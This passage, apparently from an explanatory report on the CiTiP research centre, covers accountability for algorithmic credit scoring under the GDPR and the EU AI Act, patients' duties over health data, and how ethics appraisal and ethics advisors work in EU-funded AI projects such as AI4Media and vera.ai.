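However, an explanation of this kind doesn't justify the decision. The applicant now knows that a recent move caused the refusal, but not why moving house is a good reason to refuse a loan. Vedder and Naudts had already argued that a reliable correlation can still be an unfair ground for a decision. The explanation is also hard to check. An expert in the Austrian case wanted the firm to disclose other people's scores from the six months before and after, so that the customer could verify what it had told her. The CJEU left it to the authority or court to decide whether she could see such data.

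### The AI Act's duties for lenders

The AI Act adds duties for the deployer, the organisation that uses a system. Article 86 entitles people to a clear explanation of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision that has significant adverse effects on them, and of the main elements of that decision. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies by Agent Liability EU, points out that this right applies even if a human took part in the decision. It should therefore apply to many lenders who treat a score as one factor among several.

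Article 27 requires certain deployers, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, to examine a high-risk system's possible effects on fundamental rights before first using it. They must consider which groups the system is likely to affect and report the results to an authority. Unlike the right to an explanation in the GDPR, this assessment isn't limited to people whose data the system processes.

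Articles 27 and 86 start to apply on different dates. In July 2026 the EU postponed many duties for high-risk systems, and National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses affected. Under the amended article on *Entry into Force and Application*, the part of the act that contains Article 27 applies to such systems only from 2 December 2027. Article 86 applies from the general date of 2 August 2026, because Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* does not list it among the exceptions.

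Formally, the bank already has to explain its decisions, but the scoring firm doesn't have to supply instructions with the necessary information until December 2027. The rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk start on the same day, so a court might decide that applicants can't use Article 86 before then.

It may also be unclear who the deployer is. If the bank runs the firm's software, the bank is the deployer. But if the firm runs the software and sends the bank only a number, the firm may be the deployer while the bank takes the decision. Article 86 is written as if the deployer always takes the decision. In SCHUFA, the Court of Justice solved a similar problem under the GDPR, but the courts would have to extend that solution to the AI Act.

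### How much can transparency do?

Vedder and Naudts thought transparency helps accountability but isn't the same thing. Some critics expect even less from transparency. De Laat (2018), in *Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data*, argues that people would lose privacy if datasets were published, while publishing algorithms would help people game them and could weaken companies' competitive edge. The public would gain little, because sophisticated algorithms are usually opaque even when published. De Laat concludes that, for now, only oversight bodies should get full transparency. The CJEU's solution for trade secrets is similar, but it lets the authority or court pass on some of the information.

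McGregor, Murray and Ng (2019), in *International Human Rights Law as a Framework for Algorithmic Accountability*, consider transparency necessary but insufficient. They would first ask whether an organisation should use an algorithm for a decision at all, and they think human rights law may rule out some uses. They also argue that organisations should bear more responsibility if they knowingly use a system whose effects they can't predict. Vedder and Naudts, by contrast, mostly treat unpredictability as an obstacle to giving an account. McGregor and colleagues' argument would count against the bank, but they acknowledge that human rights law places no direct obligations on companies, so the applicant would depend on the state to enforce it.

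Transparency can also arguably do more than Vedder and Naudts allow. They describe secrecy as a human decision but tend to treat technical complexity as a fact about algorithms. Yet the scoring firm also decided to average five models. It could have used a simple table that takes off 20 points for a recent move, and then anyone could see how an applicant lost the loan. De Laat recommends models that people can interpret, either by design or with the help of an explanation afterwards. A firm that must explain its scores, however complex, has a good reason to follow this advice. But a simpler model may be less accurate, in which case some people would lose loans so that others could get a better explanation.

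### Who is entitled to the account?

Under the GDPR, controllers answer mainly to the people whose data they process, and also to data protection authorities. Vedder and Naudts found this too narrow, because a body that represents only data protection may overlook other interests, such as equal opportunity. They called for technical experts, ethicists, NGOs, companies and others to share knowledge, and for monitoring of industries that rely heavily on algorithms. A field could get its own authority once its risks became clear. Codes of conduct for each sector could also help, although the GDPR mentions consulting stakeholders about them only in its preamble.

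Vedder and Naudts offer these ideas as starting points and don't say who decides when the stakeholders disagree. In lending, consumer groups would probably ask banks to take more risks, and banks would point to their losses. Vedder and Naudts admit that conflicting interests might keep some companies from taking part.

A broader forum matters most to people who are affected even though nobody has processed their data. Suppose the bank uses anonymous figures to find districts with many defaults, and stops advertising cheap loans there. For residents who never see the offer, little has changed since 2017. They have no score to ask about, so the two CJEU rulings don't help them. Article 86 of the AI Act doesn't help either, because the bank hasn't taken a decision about any of them. Article 27 would require the bank to consider the district as a group, but only if the system is high-risk, which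 a tool for placing loan advertisements probably isn't. Even then, the bank would report to an authority, not to the residents.

### What patients may owe

People who are sources of data may also owe something to others. Vedder and Spajic discuss this in their 2023 article on patients and their health data. Vedder also had a project on the same question from October 2019 to April 2023, according to researchportal.be.

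Vedder's argument about internet providers suggests one way to decide whether patients ought to share their data. If they can help prevent serious harm at little risk to themselves, they ought to share it, especially if nobody else can provide it. This duty would be weak for most patients, because research rarely depends on a single record, but stronger for someone with a rare disease. The risk isn't always small, though, for example if a leak could reveal a psychiatric illness to an employer.

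The law has mostly protected the patient's choice. The GDPR prohibits the processing of health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a substantial public interest laid down in law. The European Health Data Space Regulation of 2025 makes sharing the default. Researchers and companies will be able to apply to a public body to access health data for purposes such as research, without asking each patient. Patients can opt out without giving a reason, though national law may override the opt-out for some public purposes. Most of these rules apply from March 2029. A patient with a rare disease will be legally allowed to opt out, even though they may be failing a moral duty by doing so.

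The regulation also prohibits recipients of the data from using it to exclude people, or groups of people, from insurance or credit. This is close to the ban on certain uses of group profiles that Vedder suggested in 1998. The regulation doesn't stop a lender from building a similar profile from other data.

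## What does CiTiP's ethics work in EU-funded research consist of?

Universities, hospitals and companies that apply for EU research funding have to get their project through an ethics review, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, calls the ethics appraisal. Applicants have to describe the ethical problems in their project and commit to dealing with them, which probably explains much of the demand for partners like CiTiP. The current version of the appraisal is part of Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027.

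### From application to audit

Suppose a consortium wants to build software that predicts which lung cancer patients will benefit from an expensive drug. The applicants first fill in a table of yes-or-no questions on subjects such as human participants, personal data, animals and AI. Wherever they answer yes, they must explain the problem and what they will do about it. The University of Ljubljana's *Guide on Ethics Appraisal Procedure in Horizon Europe* (2026) gives the limit as 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words, for each of the two parts of this self-assessment, though applicants can add an annex. According to the European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021), the text becomes part of the grant agreement, so its promises may bind the consortium.

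If the proposal makes the shortlist, two ethics experts screen it, according to *Ethics in Horizon Europe* (2022), the European Commission's training slides for these experts. They can clear it outright or on the condition that the consortium appoints an independent advisor or accepts later checks. If it raises serious or complex issues, they refer it for a fuller assessment. One such issue in the slides is automated profiling that makes probabilistic judgements about individuals or groups and could stigmatise them. This covers the group profiles that worried Vedder, including those that EU law doesn't treat as personal data.

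According to Fernandez-Ranada's *Ethics Appraisal Procedure* (2026), at least four external experts carry out the fuller assessment. They can write requirements into the grant. For the lung cancer software, they might require a report on its error rates for men and women before any doctor uses it. They can declare a proposal ethically unacceptable only after a second assessment, which the Commission reserves for exceptional cases. The European Research Council, which funds research under the same programme, says in its *Ethics guidance* that only a minority of its grants raise serious or complex issues. It may require changes to a project's scope, aims or methods, but only in exceptional cases, so the appraisal mostly adds duties to projects.

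The Commission can also look at a project while it is running. In an ethics check, the Commission official in charge of the project examines how the consortium is handling ethics issues, sometimes with outside help. An ethics review is more thorough and involves up to five external experts. According to FFG, Austria's research funding agency, this monitoring can lead the Commission to reject a report or suspend payments. For a substantial breach, the Commission can order an ethics audit, and in severe cases it can reduce or end the grant.

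### Questions about AI

Karatzas (2022), a Commission ethics official, presented AI as a new part of the appraisal under Horizon Europe. The scientific evaluators now judge whether a proposed AI system is technically robust, and the ethics experts take that assessment into account.

The applicants have to explain how they will inform people about the system and its limits, and how they will avoid bias in the data and the algorithm. If the system influences human decisions, they must also describe how people will keep meaningful control. For the lung cancer software, the consortium would have to explain how the doctor could recognise a bad prediction, not just say that a doctor signs the prescription.

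Fernandez-Ranada suggests testing for bias with counterfactuals. The engineers could change a patient's recorded sex, leave everything else the same and see whether the prediction changes. If it does, they still have to find out why. Sex may affect how the drug works, or the hospital that supplied the data may have treated few women.

If a system could harm society or the environment, the applicants must also justify the need for it. This partly answers the worry that a law centre would only ask whether a system is legal. But the applicants write the justification themselves and are unlikely to conclude that their project is unnecessary.

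The appraisal also covers research and testing before a system's release. According to Wistehube, Lavoir and colleagues (2025) in *Handbook on the legal and ethical obligations to developers and deployers*, the AI Act doesn't apply to this stage, except for tests in real-world conditions. Until such tests or release, the promises in the grant may be the main AI-specific rules that apply to the system.

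### Partner or advisor?

A consortium can include a law and ethics partner, which receives a share of the budget and writes some of the reports that the grant requires. It can also get help with ethics from an independent advisor, or a board of at least three members, outside the consortium.

The rules are strictest when the ethics appraisal requires a project to appoint an ethics advisor. According to the European Commission's *Ethics Advisors and Ethics Advisory Boards* (2023), such advisors must come from outside the project and the departments doing the research, and have no conflict of interest. The project pays them, but the fee can't depend on their conclusions. They may have to report to the Commission, and they can advise it to investigate. A confidentiality agreement can't prevent them from reporting misconduct. If a consortium appoints an advisor voluntarily, the Commission strongly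 recommends independence but doesn't require it.

The Commission doesn't want advisors to work so closely with the engineers that they become part of the team. It suggests bringing in a partner if a project needs someone to develop privacy features, and having an independent advisor as well if the research is highly sensitive.

Lidia Dutkiewicz of CiTiP has done both kinds of work. According to Smuha, she gives legal and ethical guidance in AI4Media, a project on AI in the media, and is an ethics advisor in vera.ai. Vera.ai develops tools that help journalists detect disinformation, including deepfakes, according to *Fighting online disinformation with trustworthy AI solutions*, an entry in CORDIS, the EU's research database. An ethics advisor there might ask what happens if a tool labels a genuine video of a massacre as fake and newsrooms drop the story.

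Wistehube and colleagues, who work for the European Broadcasting Union, one of the project's partners, wrote vera.ai's handbook for developers. This fits the Commission's idea that partners do the work and advisors oversee it. About 15 of the handbook's 28 pages explain the AI Act, and the ethics chapter takes up about three.

### The projects under Vedder's name

In April 2024, researchportal.be listed 35 projects under Vedder's name. Of the 20 that started most recently, 11 had EU funding, including a joint doctoral programme. KU Leuven paid for most of the other nine.

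Six of the remaining ten EU projects concern health:

- CORE-MD deals with the evidence for medical devices.
- In Silico World promotes trials that use computer simulations.
- SECURED develops ways to anonymise health data and to generate artificial data.
- I3LUNG aims to tailor immunotherapy to individual lung cancer patients.
- CYLCOMED works on the cybersecurity of connected medical devices.
- PharmaLedger, which ended in 2022, dealt with the supply of medicines.

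The other four are CyberSANE and PRAETORIAN, both on protecting critical infrastructure; CORTEX2, on extended reality; and CoRoSect, on robots for insect farms. The register doesn't record what CiTiP did in each project, but some of the subjects raise questions the law doesn't settle. For example, anonymous health records from SECURED could still help an insurer profile a district.

EU law on animal experiments protects vertebrates and cephalopods, such as octopuses, but not insects. A lawyer could therefore conclude that these rules don't apply to how CoRoSect's robots treat insects, but a philosopher would probably want to know whether insects can suffer, since a farm may keep millions of them.

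### What a partner writes

*Final analysis of the legal and ethical framework of trusted AI* (Dutkiewicz and Krack, 2023), an 83-page report CiTiP produced for AI4Media, is an example of what engineers get from a partner of this kind. It examines three uses of AI: fact-checking on social media, recommendations by public broadcasters, and facial recognition in broadcasting. The supervisors were Peggy Valcke and another CiTiP media lawyer, Aleksandra Kuczerawy, not Vedder.

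Part of their task is to turn legal definitions into something an engineer can apply. Suppose a broadcaster gives its viewing records, with the names removed, to a team building a recommender system. The GDPR may still matter. Dutkiewicz and Krack explain that a dataset can start without personal data and come to contain it later, depending on the tools and other data available to whoever holds it. The team would therefore have to check again before combining the records with, say, subscribers' addresses. It would also have to consider how much time and money someone would need to identify a viewer.

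The report gives less space to ethics than to law. In the chapter on generative AI, about six of the 24 pages deal with ethical issues, such as chatbots that seem human, the uniformity of creative work and environmental harm. The report also lists ethical issues of recommender systems and possible solutions. No chapter is about changes that AI4Media's engineers made to their own systems.

Reports like this also go out of date quickly. Dutkiewicz and Krack discussed duties that the European Parliament had proposed for foundation models in the AI Act, but lawmakers rewrote those duties before adopting the act in 2024. The vera.ai handbook is from September 2025, before the duties for high-risk systems were postponed.

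### Fitting AI principles to food safety

An engineer or regulator can do little with a principle such as "fairness" until someone explains what it means in a particular field. Salvatore Sapienza and Vedder tried to do this for food safety with a model called P-SAFETY. Sapienza's doctoral thesis, *Ethical Perspectives on Big Data in Agri-Food* (2021), includes a chapter on the model, and Vedder commented on the thesis before it was finished.

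The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) advises the EU on risks from products such as pesticides. It has no laboratories of its own and depends on data from companies, researchers and member states. It has been exploring machine learning for tasks such as reviewing studies and predicting how much of a substance people will consume. Sapienza and Vedder propose five principles for this work:

- **Security:** EFSA should protect companies' confidential data and people's answers to food surveys, and prevent tampering with the data.
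- **Accountability:** somebody must answer for a model's errors even if the data were good and the software worked. This is difficult when companies submit results from their own algorithms, because EFSA may lack the money and expertise to check them.
- **Fairness:** models should take account of minority diets, such as those of vegans or ethnic minorities.
- **Explainability:** if nobody can explain how a model reached its result, EFSA should check it against a conventional method with fixed rules.
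- **Transparency:** independent researchers should be able to examine source code and performance scores as well as the raw data.

The P stands for privacy, which Sapienza and Vedder call a "meta-principle" because it affects how to apply the other five. They don't list it separately because EFSA's models don't make decisions about individuals, and EFSA mostly works with combined survey answers, to which data protection law often doesn't apply. But privacy limits transparency, since outside researchers should not see anyone's food diary. It also makes security more important, because a diary can reveal that someone fasts during Ramadan or has diabetes.

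Fairness in this model is close to Vedder's older concern with averages. Suppose 20 of 1,000 people in a survey eat 200 grams of a leaf vegetable a day, and the others never eat it. The average is 4 grams. If pesticide residue makes it unsafe to eat more than 100 grams of the vegetable a day, the average looks harmless, but the 20 people eat twice the safe amount. Assessors usually consider heavy consumers too, but they could still miss a group this small.

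The advice on explainability is the most useful, because EU food law already gives companies some reason to follow it. Under the precautionary principle, regulators may restrict a product while the science is uncertain. Sapienza and Vedder count a model's opacity as part of that uncertainty, so a company that relied on an opaque model would risk a stricter decision. Their advice on fairness is vaguer, since they give no test for whether a model accounts well enough for a minority diet. They present the principles as broad guidance and have not tested them in practice.

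### Research that others could misuse

Harm can also come from people outside a project. Vedder has served on KU Leuven's committee on dual use, military use and misuse of research. Dual use means that a civilian technology also has military applications. For example, software that steers delivery drones could steer armed ones. Misuse is broader and includes crime and repression.

Horizon Europe funds only civilian research, but its results may still be open to abuse. The Commission handles terrorism and weapons in a separate security screening. The ethics appraisal covers other kinds of misuse. Fernandez-Ranada gives the example of surveillance technology that could restrict civil liberties.

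A forger could, for example, run a fake video through a deepfake detector like those in vera.ai and keep improving the video until it passes. Keeping the detector secret would make this harder, but CORDIS describes open-source algorithms as part of the project's approach, and openness lets journalists and researchers check how a tool works.

### Can a paid ethicist change a project?

Ethicists in a consortium depend on the people whose work they examine. A partner who delays one project may not be invited to join the next, and engineers can treat an ethics report as one more document to submit. An independent advisor only partly avoids this problem, because the consortium usually chooses and pays the advisor.

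The Commission itself warns against "tick-box" approvals in its 2023 guidance and says that an advisor must not become a "symbolic cipher". SHERPA, an EU-funded project on the ethics of AI, warned that the EU could end up funding AI projects that damage human rights. It recommended that applicants cover the ethical use of AI in their self-assessment, and the Commission now asks about it there. These warnings make the criticism plausible, but they don't show how often ethics work fails.

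The best reply is that a partner can influence a design while it is still easy to change. At the first meeting about the lung cancer software, an ethicist could ask for data from hospitals that treat more women. An advisor who first sees the project in an annual report might only be able to have a warning added to the manual. The Commission wants consortia to consult advisors before making important decisions, but a partner who works with the engineers every week will probably hear about those decisions sooner. Working so closely with the engineers also threatens the partner's independence, which is a good reason to have an advisor as well.

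Vedder and Custers pointed out that early involvement can't catch everything. The Commission asks applicants to plan for risks after deployment, but its checks take place during the project. If hospitals start using the software three years after the grant ends, the consortium may no longer be paying anyone to look for problems.

The final AI4Media analysis arrived in the 38th month of a 48-month project, although an initial analysis had preceded it. According to its version history, Dutkiewicz and Krack revised the draft after reviewers from IBM and a university in Bucharest commented on it. A similar log for the software, with each request from the ethicists and the engineers' response, would show what the engineers did with the advice they got. It would be much better evidence of influence than the number of reports.
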